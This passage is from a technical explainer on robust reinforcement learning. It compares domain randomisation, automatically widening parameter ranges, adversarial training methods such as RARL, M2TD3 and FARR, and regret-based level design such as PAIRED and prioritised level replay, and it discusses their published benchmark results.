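Unlike physical changes, changes in colour, texture or lighting should not affect what the agent does. Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) use this difference to separate visual from physical randomisation in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*.

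Randomisation can help a great deal. Akkaya and colleagues trained a vision network on labelled simulated images, without reinforcement learning, to estimate the orientation of a Rubik's cube. Without randomisation, its error was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomisation, the error rose to 6.5° on simulated images but fell to 7.8° on real ones, which made the network usable outside the simulator.

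Randomisation can impair a reinforcement learning agent's training. When Slaoui and colleagues varied the background of a pole-balancing task over an eighth of all colours, the agent learned more slowly than on a white background. With half of all colours, it also reached a lower score. In a car-racing task with every colour allowed, the agent trained with randomisation failed to learn.

Their remedy is to train on one appearance only. For each image s, the method also makes a recoloured copy φ(s), and it penalises the network if its internal features f differ between the two:

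$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{RL}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(s)-f(\phi(s))\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the pole-balancing task, agents trained this way learned about as fast as agents without randomisation and still scored well on other colours. The penalty would be harmful when randomising friction or mass, because the agent needs to notice those changes.

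Randomising geometry may also deserve more effort than randomising colours. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared changes of background, lighting and clutter with changes of camera position and table height. Geometric changes improved success most, both in simulation and on real robots, although using all five together was best.

### Layouts

A rule for placing objects at random can seem reasonable and still exclude most of the interesting levels. Suppose a program makes each of a maze's 169 tiles a wall with probability one half. Every arrangement is then equally likely, but about 95% of the mazes have between 72 and 97 walls, and the program will almost never produce an open room. Drawing the number of walls uniformly, and then their positions, makes sparse and dense mazes equally common. A path-finding program can then discard mazes with no route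 to the goal.

### Transition noise, and when to train without it

Noise can also make the outcome of an action less predictable. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found cases where agents tested with this noise did better if they had trained without it, although a developer who expects noise in use would normally train with it. They built small versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout and listed the probability of every transition between game states. They then added random numbers to these probabilities and rescaled them to sum to one, which allowed moves that the normal rules forbid.

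One group of agents trained in the noisy game and another in the clean game, for 1,000 episodes each, and both were tested in the noisy game. With results averaged over 500 agents, the clean-trained group scored higher in several mazes and games, at both low and high noise. It also scored higher when the changes had a clear meaning, such as ghosts that could teleport.

The noise-trained agents did better in other cases. Bono and colleagues measured the share of combinations of game state and action that only one of the two groups had explored. This share was larger, on average, where noisy training won, though the association was moderate, with rank correlations of 0.43 in PacMan and 0.26 in Pong. This suggests that noise helps when it leads the agent into situations it would otherwise never meet, and that when it doesn't, it mainly makes it harder to learn which actions are good.

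The main experiments used learners that store a separate value for each state and action, so they are weak evidence about neural networks on robots. They do justify the easy precaution of also training one agent without noise, on the same budget, and testing it under noise. The same precaution applies to physical parameters. For the bicycle robot, policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally in simulation, and varying the motor gains brought no clear benefit on the real robot.

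Developers of language-model agents have borrowed the method too, for example by randomising user queries, tool descriptions and runtime errors, as in *AgentRobustBench* (2026).

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

If the ranges are too narrow, they may exclude the conditions of real use. If they are too wide, the agent may learn cautious behaviour that is acceptable in all conditions but not good in any. For example, a robot may walk slowly on dry ground because the floor might be icy. Tiboni and colleagues describe this as trading the best possible performance for robustness.

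The best protection against both errors is to measure the robot first. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends identifying the important physical properties as accurately as practical and randomising only the uncertainty that remains. Weighing the robot, for example, removes most of the need to randomise its mass.

Besides the width of a range, the developer also has to choose the distribution within it. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near that value. Suppose the stiffness of a joint could be anything from 0.1 to 10, and the true value is 0.15. If the developer draws the stiffness uniformly, only 1% of levels have a stiffness below 0.2. If the developer draws its logarithm uniformly instead, 15% do. For a quantity that is uncertain by a factor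 of 100, the logarithmic choice is usually more sensible.

Wide uniform ranges can also make training unstable. In one of Mehta and colleagues' pushing tasks, the uniformly randomised agent learned good behaviour at first but later lost it. In a reaching task with eight parameters, agents from different training runs varied widely in quality. Mehta and colleagues attribute this instability to the constant mixture of easy and hard levels, which can make an agent learn and unlearn the same behaviour. Saving the agent regularly and keeping the best version helps, as long as the final score comes from different levels than those used to choose that version. Another remedy is to start with narrow ranges.

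### Ranges that widen with success

The best-known schedule of this kind is OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation, which Akkaya and colleagues developed for a robot hand. Training starts on a single level, with settings measured on the real hand. Now and then the algorithm sets one parameter to the lower or upper edge of its current range, draws the others as usual, and runs the agent. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, the algorithm moves the edge outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a low threshold, it moves the edge back in.

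Strictly speaking, this is no longer domain randomisation, because the distribution depends on the agent's success. But the algorithm adds harder levels only after the agent has done well at the edge of the current distribution, rather than seeking out levels on which the agent does badly.

Akkaya and colleagues measure the width of the ranges by their entropy, which here is the average logarithm of the width over the d parameters:

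$$H=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\text{high}_i-\text{low}_i)$$

The test task was to turn a block to up to 50 orientations in a row without dropping it. The simulated test used levels from hand-chosen ranges, so it favoured the policies trained on those ranges.

| Policy | Mean successes in simulation | Mean successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy with hand-tuned ranges, original test | 43.4 | 18.8 |
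| Same policy, tested again on the changed hand | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, hand-chosen ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two 14-day policies had the same network and training settings. The one trained with automatic widening had 2 fewer successes on the manually chosen levels and more than 10 additional successes on the real hand. The entropies imply that its ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average. However, nobody had retuned the manual ranges after the hand and the simulator changed, and the older policy had scored 18.8 when its ranges matched the equipment. Each real-hand score also comes from only one trained policy and ten trials. The results support automatic widening more as a substitute for repeated manual tuning than as a way to outperform a careful engineer on the same budget.

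Akkaya and colleagues also trained new policies on the widened ranges from the start. These policies learned more slowly than the one whose ranges grew, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning further. Growing the ranges from a single level therefore speeds up learning, although this comparison doesn't separate the effect of gradual widening from that of the easy start.

### Maximising entropy, and stepping back

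Automatic widening uses data inefficiently, because a result at one edge of a parameter's range can move only that edge. With 17 parameters there are 34 edges. Tiboni and colleagues report that OpenAI's implementation uses half of all episodes to test edges. At that share, each edge gets one episode in 68 on average.

Their own method, called DORAEMON, adjusts all the parameters together. It looks for the most spread-out distribution ν on which the agent still succeeds often enough:

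$$\max_{\nu}\ H(\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{success}\mid\nu)\ge\alpha$$

After each batch of training, the algorithm estimates how often the agent would succeed under a slightly different distribution. It does this without new episodes, by reweighting the old ones to match that distribution. Limiting how much the distribution changes per step keeps these estimates usable. If the success rate falls below α, the algorithm first moves to a nearby distribution on which the agent succeeds more often.

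The constraint also limits the harm from impossible levels. For example, a cart whose motor can push with at most half the cart's weight can hold its place on slopes up to 30°. If slopes are sampled uniformly and the cart holds every slope it physically can, a required success rate of α = 0.5 lets the range grow to 60° in each direction, while α = 0.9 limits it to about 33°. Tiboni and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their experiments. They prefer a success rate to an average return because a few disastrous returns on impossible levels can drag down an average.

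They compared the methods on the box-pushing task, with 17 randomised parameters and 30 attempts per method on the real robot.

| Training | Success over the full simulated ranges | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0.02% | 0% |
| Automatic widening | 30% | 27% |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% |

The fixed wide ranges were worse than no randomisation, and none of the ten policies trained on them learned anything useful. Widening many ranges at once helps explain this, because it makes almost every level unusual in several ways. If a developer doubles the width of 17 ranges, only one level in 131,072 still lies inside all the original ones.

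Gradually widening the ranges can also fail. In two simulated tasks, DORAEMON's agents got worse late in training, probably because they met levels that were too hard or impossible. *HORIZON* (Bai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reloads an earlier agent when this happens. It trains simulated four-legged robots and sorts the physical parameters into seven groups, including motor strength, body mass, pushes and ground contact. The algorithm widens one group at a time and accepts the new range only if the robot stays upright long enough, follows its commands, and has not got worse on the levels it had already mastered. Otherwise it restores the saved agent and later tries a range between the last successful one and the one that failed. Wider motor ranges failed at first but succeeded after some training on intermediate ones.

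When Bai and colleagues used the widest ranges from the start, training collapsed because the robots fell too soon for their episodes to contain much to learn from. Widening only four of the seven groups gave better results than widening all seven. In a stress test that pushed all seven groups beyond realistic values at once, the four-group agents succeeded 36.8% of the time and the seven-group agents 28.1%. The four-group agents did worse when tested on the omitted groups. With extreme starting positions alone, for example, they succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 99% for the seven-group agents. Bai and colleagues also used similar stress tests to help choose the four groups, which may make the result look better than it is. Still, adding every available parameter is clearly not a safe default.

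### The arithmetic of rare levels

All of these schedules respond to average success over many levels, so they don't adjust to a rare kind of level on which the agent always fails. Random draws also seldom include such levels. If a kind of level has probability p, the chance of never meeting it in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, this is 37% after 10,000 draws and still 5% after 30,000.

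An agent learns little from meeting the level once. Only 1 episode in 10,000 is of this kind, however long training continues, so the agent sees three examples on average in 30,000 episodes. If it needs 1,000 attempts to learn the skill, it will need about 10 million episodes. Training also puts little pressure on the agent to retain the skill, because going from certain failure to certain success on these levels raises the mean success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

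Random sampling rarely produces levels that require several parameters to be extreme at once, because the probabilities multiply when parameters are drawn independently. Suppose a robot falls only when friction, motor strength, load and delay are each in the worst tenth of their ranges. If each is drawn uniformly, this happens in one level in 10,000 on average. Widening the ranges automatically doesn't remove the problem, because it sets one parameter at a time to the edge of its range and draws the rest as usual.

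Random edits to a maze show the same effect. If each edit changes one of 169 tiles at random, a particular tile is changed once in 169 edits on average. A structure that needs three particular changes appears after three edits only once in about 800,000 attempts, even if their order doesn't matter. If a score could be used to keep each useful change and undo the others, building the structure would take about 310 edits on average.

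A developer who knows which rare levels matter can simply sample them more often. Reserving 1% of episodes for the four-fault case makes it about 100 times more frequent and takes only 1% of the episodes away from everything else. This is still domain randomisation, because the distribution is fixed. Reserving episodes cannot help with a failure that nobody has thought of.

### Active domain randomisation as the borderline case

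Active domain randomisation, the method of Mehta and colleagues, learns which parts of the given ranges to draw levels from. It shares the abbreviation ADR with OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation. The developer still sets the ranges and names one reference level, normally the simulator's default.

The agent runs once on a proposed level and once on the reference level. A second network, the discriminator, predicts from the agent's movements which level they came from. The easier the proposed level is to recognise, the higher the reward for the samplers that proposed it. There are 10 or 15 samplers, and their training rule favours differences between them so that they don't all propose the same level. The agent trains only on the proposed levels.

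Because the score depends on the current agent's behaviour, the method is an adversary under the definition used here. It is still close to randomisation because it keeps the developer's ranges and rewards variety. On the moon lander, the samplers drew almost uniformly for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent had mastered them, then moved to weak ones. The resulting agent handled weak engines that the uniformly randomised agent could not, even though a quarter of the uniform agent's levels had come from that difficult region. On two real robot arms, with five policies per method, active sampling gave results similar to or better than those of uniform sampling, with less variation.

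The comparison was not quite equal because active sampling required roughly twice as much simulation. Both agents trained for a million steps, but active sampling also ran the agent on the reference level for every proposed level.

The score is also imperfect because it measures unusual movement, which does not always mean failure. An agent may rightly push harder on a rough surface, and the discriminator can recognise the level from that alone. Impossible levels are also easy to recognise. When the lander's range still began at 6, the samplers clustered in the region where landing was almost impossible, and the agent learned poorly. Mehta and colleagues noticed the clustering, found the cause and raised the lower limit to 8. Uniform draws would have spread the same useless episodes throughout training, making them much harder to spot.

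## Adversaries that lower the agent's reward

Active domain randomisation looks for unusual movement. A more direct approach is to give the adversary the negative of the agent's reward, so if the agent earns 300 points in an episode, the adversary earns −300. This is a zero-sum game because the two rewards always add up to zero. The training aims at the worst-case objective, which is the highest return on the worst level.

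### The game, step by step

The best-known version is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two neural networks act in the same simulation. The agent moves the robot's joints, and at every time step the adversary applies forces to chosen parts of the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. Training alternates between them:

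1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent to raise its return.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary to lower that return.
3. Repeat, so that each side adapts to the other's latest behaviour.

The developer has to cap the forces, because an adversary with unlimited strength would simply pin the robot to the floor.

An adversary can also set physical parameters such as mass and friction, and it is stronger if it can change them during an episode. For example, it could make a robot heavy as it lifts a leg and light as it lands, instead of having to choose a single mass in advance. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRLS* that adversaries with and without this ability lead to the same solution in an idealised case where the adversary can choose the outcome of every state and action independently. Real masses don't fit that case, because one mass affects the outcomes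 in every state. A developer who expects the mass to stay constant therefore has good reason to train against an adversary that keeps it constant.

### Why alternating training can diverge

Alternation can fail even in a very simple game. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, give an example in which the agent chooses a number x, the adversary chooses a number y, and the agent's return is

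$$f(x,y)=y^2-x^2+\alpha xy$$

The solution is x = y = 0, where neither side can gain by changing its value. For a given y, the agent's best choice is x = αy/2. For a given x, the adversary's best choice is y = −αx/2. If the two sides take turns making their best choice, each full round multiplies y by −α²/4. The magnitude of y shrinks to a quarter each round when α = 1, but grows 2.25-fold when α = 3, going from 1 to about 58 in five rounds.

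Small simultaneous steps avoid this. If both sides update at the same time, each moving by 0.1 times its own slope, their distance from the solution shrinks by about 15% per step, even with α = 3. Above a step size of about 0.31, this procedure diverges too.

When an adversary learns much faster than the agent controlling a robot, it can switch to a new attack by the time the agent has adapted to the last one. The agent then loses the first skill while learning the second. Early in training, a fast adversary may also knock the robot over before the agent has earned any reward to learn from. Shortening each training phase helps, but Tanabe and colleagues point out that the agent's training data still go out of date each time the adversary changes its behaviour.

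### A critic that takes the parameters as input

Their own method, M2TD3, deals with both problems. It builds on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control that trains two kinds of network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the return that will follow an action. An ordinary critic sees only the state s and the action a, so if friction differs between episodes, it learns a blurred average. M2TD3's critic also receives the parameters ω:

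$$Q(s,a,\omega)=r_\omega(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega)]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state and μ the agent's policy. Old data stay usable because the critic knows which friction produced them. The critic can also estimate the return under a friction that the current episode doesn't have, and its slope with respect to ω gives the direction in which a change would hurt the agent most. Training then runs as follows:

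1. Draw a setting of the parameters, keep it for one episode, and store the setting with the data. The draws are uniform for the first 100,000 steps and later concentrate around the suspected worst settings.
2. Train the critic on a random batch of stored data.
3. At every second step, compare five candidates for the worst setting and pick the one with the lowest predicted return.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the predicted return on that candidate, and at the same time adjust the candidate to lower it.
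5. Replace a candidate with a random draw if it nearly duplicates another or is rarely the worst.

Training against several candidates for the worst setting is useful because a policy can have several weak spots. With only one candidate, the policy may become robust around that setting and still perform poorly elsewhere. When Tanabe and colleagues trained a cart to balance a pole of unknown mass, the average worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The average with five candidates was 541 when the method did not replace those that were rarely the worst.

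### Populations of adversaries

Training several adversaries is another way to cover several weaknesses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need for this with a robot that walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the robot trains against one predictable adversary, it learns to lean into the expected wind and may become unstable when that wind stops.

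Suppose, for example, that leaning north earns the agent 1.0 in a north wind and 0 in a south wind, leaning south earns the reverse, and walking carefully earns 0.7 in both. Against a single adversary that blows from the north, the agent's best choice is to lean north. The adversary then switches to a south wind, the agent learns to lean south, and its worst-case reward stays at 0. Against two adversaries that blow from opposite sides, leaning either way earns 0.5 on average, so walking carefully becomes the best choice.

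RAP, a method from Vinitsky and colleagues, starts with several randomly initialised adversaries. It picks one at random for each episode and trains each adversary only on the episodes in which it took part. The reward does not require the adversaries to differ, so Vinitsky and colleagues rely on the random initialisation and on the agent becoming vulnerable to new attacks when it specialises against old ones. A larger population covers more attacks, but each adversary gets less training.

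In tests of RAP on three simulated robots, adversaries added their own commands to the agent's. Agents trained against a single adversary remained vulnerable to new ones and weren't consistently more robust, whereas training against a population improved robustness in every case examined. When the tests changed mass and friction, RAP performed about as well as domain randomisation, even though only the domain-randomised agents had trained directly on the ranges used for validation.

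Their way of choosing training settings is also worth copying. They chose settings by performance on separate validation tasks and then tested on eight other tasks, because a high return against an adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak.

### Impossible levels

An adversary rewarded only for low returns will choose impossible levels if it can, like the one that walled off the goal in the maze. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) show how this affects the agent in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. In their Lava World, the agent searches a small platform for a hidden goal. It loses a point per step, for up to 20 steps, and stepping into the surrounding lava loses it 15 points and ends the episode. The adversary learned to put the goal in the lava, where the agent could never gain by finding it. The agent then learned to jump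 straight into the lava, because it lost fewer points that way than by searching the platform in vain. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava.

Their remedy, FARR, asks the developer for a minimum return λ. A level counts as feasible if some policy can earn at least λ on it, and the adversary pays a large penalty K for choosing any other level. In the notation used earlier, the two sides play for

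$$U^\lambda(\pi,\theta)=\begin{cases}K & \text{if }\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\theta)<\lambda\\ V(\pi,\theta) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The adversary is trained to lower this number, so a large K drives it away from infeasible levels. Because K is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect what the agent should do.

In the earlier example with levels A, B and C, a threshold of 0.5 removes C, where the best available return is 0.1. On A and B, the worst return is 0.8 for P2, 0.1 for P3 and zero for P1, so the worst-case rule now selects P2 instead of the uniformly poor P3. But if the specialist P4, which scores 1.0 on C and zero elsewhere, is available, C counts as feasible and the rule selects P3 again. Feasibility guarantees only that each level has some policy that can handle it, not that a single policy can handle them all.

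The developer usually doesn't know which levels are feasible, so FARR trains a separate agent on each proposed level to find out. In each round, it adds three random levels to a collection, finds the mixture of collected levels that is hardest for the agents trained so far, and trains a new agent on that mixture. The adversary is therefore limited by the random levels it can mix, and every level requires an extra training run. Lanier and colleagues list the lack of a direct search for hard levels as a limitation.

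FARR had the best worst-case return on reachable goals in Lava World. Regret, the other common way to handle impossible levels, shifted training towards reachable goals, but its worst-case return on them was lower. In three simulated robot tasks, the adversary chose the distribution of sideways pushes, and Lanier and colleagues tried three thresholds per robot. FARR did well at all of them, while the ordinary worst-case adversary consistently chose pushes that prevented learning. Domain randomisation and regret gave suitable training at only some thresholds.

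The test counted only levels above the threshold λ that FARR had used in training, which the other methods were not given. Part of FARR's advantage therefore comes from the developer's knowledge of what return to expect. If λ is too high, training leaves out levels that are hard but manageable, and if it is too low, training again includes nearly hopeless ones.

### Over-cautious policies

A policy can be too cautious even when every level is solvable, particularly if training prepares it for a stronger adversary than it will face. Tanabe and colleagues compared their method with M3DDPG, which trains policies as if the parameters could change for the worse at every time step. To make the comparison fair, they rebuilt their method on DDPG, the older algorithm behind M3DDPG. On a two-legged running robot with unknown friction, their rebuilt method, which kept friction constant within an episode,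 averaged 3,500 points over all frictions and 2,240 on the worst. M3DDPG averaged 1,010 and scored −130 on the worst. Training for a stronger adversary lowered the robot's average score without improving its worst case. M3DDPG had the lower worst-case return in 17 of the study's 19 tasks.

Another remedy is to train on a mixture of bad settings instead of the single worst one. SoftM2TD3, a variant of M2TD3, weights each of its five candidate settings by how often it has recently been the worst. Early in training the weights are nearly equal, which resembles domain randomisation, and later they can concentrate on one candidate. SoftM2TD3 beat domain randomisation on the worst case in 15 of 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3. But it did not reliably improve average return, which was higher than M2TD3's in only 9 of the 19. EPOpt, which Vinitsky and colleagues describe, similarly uses CVaR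 to train on a small percentage of the worst-performing settings.

Control engineers have long used a method called H-infinity control, which instead limits the ratio of loss to disturbance. Suppose a push of 1 newton makes a robot lose 2 points and a push of 10 newtons makes it lose 30. An adversary rewarded for the total loss chooses the larger push. If its reward is the loss divided by the square of the force, it compares 2/1 with 30/100 and chooses the smaller push. The agent then trains against small disturbances that do disproportionate harm, and the adversary has less reason to use overwhelming force. The loss must exclude points the robot would have lost anyway, or the adversary would get an enormous reward for a tiny push while the robot was already falling.

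### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

These methods are hard to compare when they run on different base algorithms. Tanabe and colleagues ran RARL on DDPG but domain randomisation on the newer TD3, and RARL had the lower worst-case return in 18 of 19 tasks. Some of that gap may come from DDPG, because replacing TD3 with DDPG in their own method cut the worst-case return from 2,830 to 1,190 on the walking robot with unknown friction.

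The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) of Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues compares methods that all build on TD3 and use the same network design. It has six tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, each with sets of forces like those in RARL and sets of physical parameters like those in M2TD3. The table lists the largest parameter set for each task, with the simulator's default values in brackets. Smaller sets vary only the first parameter or the first two, in a few cases over a slightly different range.

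| Task | Parameters and ranges (defaults) |
|---|---|
| Ant: walk forward on four legs | Torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33); front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04); front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah: run forward on two legs | Friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4); torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36); back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper: hop forward on one leg | Friction 0.1–3.0 (1.00); torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53); thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
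| HumanoidStandup: get up from the ground | Torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32); right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77); left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |
| InvertedPendulum: balance a pole on a cart | Pole mass 1.0–31.0 (4.90); cart mass 1.0–11.0 (9.42) |
| Walker: walk forward on two legs | Friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7); torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53); thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |

These ranges are much wider than ordinary measurement error. One of the Ant's legs can weigh 75 times its default, and the Hopper's default torso mass lies outside the range set for it.

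The published comparison covers the three-parameter sets, and therefore five of the six tasks, since the pendulum has only two parameters. Each method trained for five million steps with ten random seeds. The test laid an even grid over the parameter ranges, kept the parameters fixed within each episode, and ran five episodes per seed at every grid point. Worst-case performance is the return at the worst grid point, and average performance is the mean over the grid. To compare tasks with different point scales, Zouitine and colleagues rescale each return v:

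$$\text{score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

Plain TD3, trained only on the default parameters, therefore scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1. A negative score means the method did worse than training without any variation.

| Normalised score | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worst case:** TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
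| Domain randomisation | 0.06 | **1.07** | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| RARL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| M2TD3 | **1** | 1 | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| **Average:** TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | **1.65** | **2.31** | **2.08** | **1.15** | **1.22** | **1.68** |
| RARL | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

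Zouitine and colleagues write that domain randomisation beat RARL in the worst case except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. But in both their normalised and raw scores, domain randomisation was ahead on those three tasks and RARL was ahead on Ant and HumanoidStandup.

Several of these differences are too small to trust. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's worst-case lead over TD3, which defines one unit of the normalised score, is about 7,300 points, but the standard deviation between M2TD3's ten seeds is 24,300. If a clear difference means more than two standard errors, domain randomisation clearly beat RARL in the worst case on HalfCheetah and Walker, RARL clearly won on Ant, and neither was clearly better on the other two tasks. By the same standard, M2TD3 had a clearly better worst case than domain randomisation only on Ant, while domain randomisation had a clearly better average on Ant, HalfCheetah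 and Hopper.

The average scores also favour domain randomisation, because its agents trained on the same uniform distribution that the grid represents. A developer whose robots mostly have near-default masses would need an average weighted towards those masses. The worst-case scores are probably too low for every method, because the lowest of many five-episode averages tends to be low partly by chance.

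However, RARL's average score was below plain TD3's on three of the five tasks. A fifth method, which lets the adversary mix its own commands into the agent's, had worst-case scores below TD3's on all five tasks. That adversary never changes mass or friction, so its agents had trained against a different kind of disturbance from the one they were tested on.

### How training for the average can win on the worst case

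A policy that maximised the worst-case return would do at least as well as domain randomisation in the worst setting. M2TD3 sometimes does worse, so its training must not have found the best policy in those cases. Searching for the worst setting while the policy keeps changing is harder than improving an average over random draws, and this difficulty can outweigh the benefit of having the right objective.

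The worst-case return equals the average return minus the gap between average and worst. Domain randomisation tends to have a higher average, and M2TD3 tends to have a smaller gap. Results from Tanabe and colleagues show how the balance shifts between tasks:

| Task and range | Method | Average | Worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1–3.0 | Domain randomisation | 8,110 | **6,760** | 1,350 |
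| | M2TD3 | 6,000 | 5,270 | 730 |
| HalfCheetah, friction 0.1–4.0 | Domain randomisation | 5,930 | **3,190** | 2,740 |
| | M2TD3 | 3,890 | 3,140 | 750 |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass 1–31 | Domain randomisation | 932 | 318 | 614 |
| | M2TD3 | 966 | **822** | 144 |

With the narrower friction range, domain randomisation leads by 2,110 points on average, and its larger gap offsets only 620 points of that lead. With the wider range, its gap doubles and the two methods nearly tie. For the pendulum, its gap is four times as large as the other method's, and it has no average lead to offset the difference.

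This suggests a simple check before building an adversary. The developer can train with domain randomisation, test the agent on a grid of settings and measure the gap between its average and worst results. If the gap is small, an adversary can add little, and better ordinary training may raise the worst case more. The case for an adversary is much stronger if the agent does well almost everywhere but fails badly in one small part of the grid, as with the pendulum.

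### Solving one fixed level at a time

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) later introduced IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), which avoids the simultaneous game. It trains an ordinary agent on one setting, searches for the setting where the current policy does worst, trains a second specialist there, and repeats. At each moment, the combined policy follows the specialist with the most pessimistic prediction among those that have seen similar states. If none has, it uses a policy trained with domain randomisation. The policy stays fixed during each search, so the agent and the adversary can't keep adapting to each other at the same time.

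Zouitine and colleagues compared IWOCS with the scores Tanabe and colleagues had published for 11 tasks with two or three parameters. All methods had four or five million training steps, which IWOCS divided among its policies. The version of IWOCS that searched for bad settings on a grid had the best worst-case return on 7 of the 11 tasks. The version with an automatic search, which can handle more parameters, beat all the older methods on 6. Both versions did poorly on the two Ant tasks. On the other nine, both had a better average return than domain randomisation, which Zouitine and colleagues attribute partly to the fallback policy. These results support combining random training with adversarial search more than replacing one with the other.

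The size of the improvement is uncertain. Zouitine and colleagues report that, on average, the grid version improved on TD3 2.04 times as much as M2TD3 did. Without the two Hopper tasks, which contribute about half of the total, the average is 1.22. The rescaling also seems to contain an error, because in five of the 11 tasks the published scores match the original data only if TD3's return is off by a factor of ten. On the two-parameter HumanoidStandup task, for example, TD3's worst-case return was about 73,000 and M2TD3's was 65,000, yet the rescaling treats M2TD3 as the better method. The error doesn't change how the other methods rank within each task, but it makes the overall average unreliable.

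The search can also stop too early. In four of ten runs on that HumanoidStandup task, IWOCS found the same worst setting twice and stopped with a worst-case return of 56,700. The other six runs found different settings in later rounds and ended between 68,800 and 74,600. A developer could run the search from several starting settings and keep the policy with the highest worst-case return.

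## Choosing environments by regret or by learnability

An adversary that only tries to lower the agent's return needs extra rules to stop it from choosing impossible levels. Scoring levels by regret or learnability removes the need for these rules, because both scores are zero on an impossible level, such as a maze with no route to the goal. The algorithms PAIRED, robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL use these scores or estimates of them.

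### PAIRED

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates regret by using a second agent in place of the unknown best policy. This antagonist trains alongside the protagonist, which is the agent the developer actually wants. Dennis and colleagues repeat four steps:

1. A third neural network, the generator, builds a level.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
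3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It trains the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

If a level is impossible, both agents score zero and the generator gets no reward. To get a reward, the generator has to find a level that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't solve reliably. Once the protagonist masters that level, the generator has to find another.

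Using the antagonist's best attempt, rather than its average, changes the estimate. Suppose both agents solve a level half the time, and solving it gives a return of 1. With four attempts, the antagonist succeeds at least once in 15 cases out of 16, so the estimate averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, close to the true regret of 0.5. Comparing the two agents' averages would have given zero. But if neither agent has ever solved the level, the estimate is zero even if a better policy could easily solve it.

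The generator is hard to train because it receives a single reward after placing dozens of objects, with no sign of which placements helped. It also tends to produce similar levels. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, later variants of PAIRED improved results by training one agent to imitate the other and by strongly rewarding the generator for less predictable choices. But generators trained by reinforcement learning still tend to do worse than methods that replay stored levels.

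### Robust prioritised level replay

Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs no learned generator. It keeps a buffer of high-scoring levels and chooses at random, again and again, between two activities:

- **Exploring:** draw new levels at random, run the agent on them, and store those that score higher than the worst levels in the buffer.
- **Replaying:** pick a level from the buffer, train the agent on it and update its score. The choice favours high scores, but also levels that the agent has not replayed for a long time, because their scores describe an older version of the agent.

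Standard PLR trains the agent during both activities, while robust PLR trains it only during replay. The theoretical reason, as *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* explains, is that an agent that trains only on levels selected for regret follows a minimax-regret strategy if training reaches equilibrium. Discarding training data can therefore improve the result, but it also makes each training update take more computation. In one comparison by Rutherford and colleagues, a run of robust PLR took 84 minutes and a run of standard PLR took 42.

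Errors at the top of the ranking are harmful because the top levels are replayed so often. The Minigrid experiments by Rutherford and colleagues used mazes like those described earlier and a buffer of 8,000 levels. If the chance of replaying a level is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, the top 100 levels in that buffer receive 54% of the score-based draws.

### Two estimates of regret

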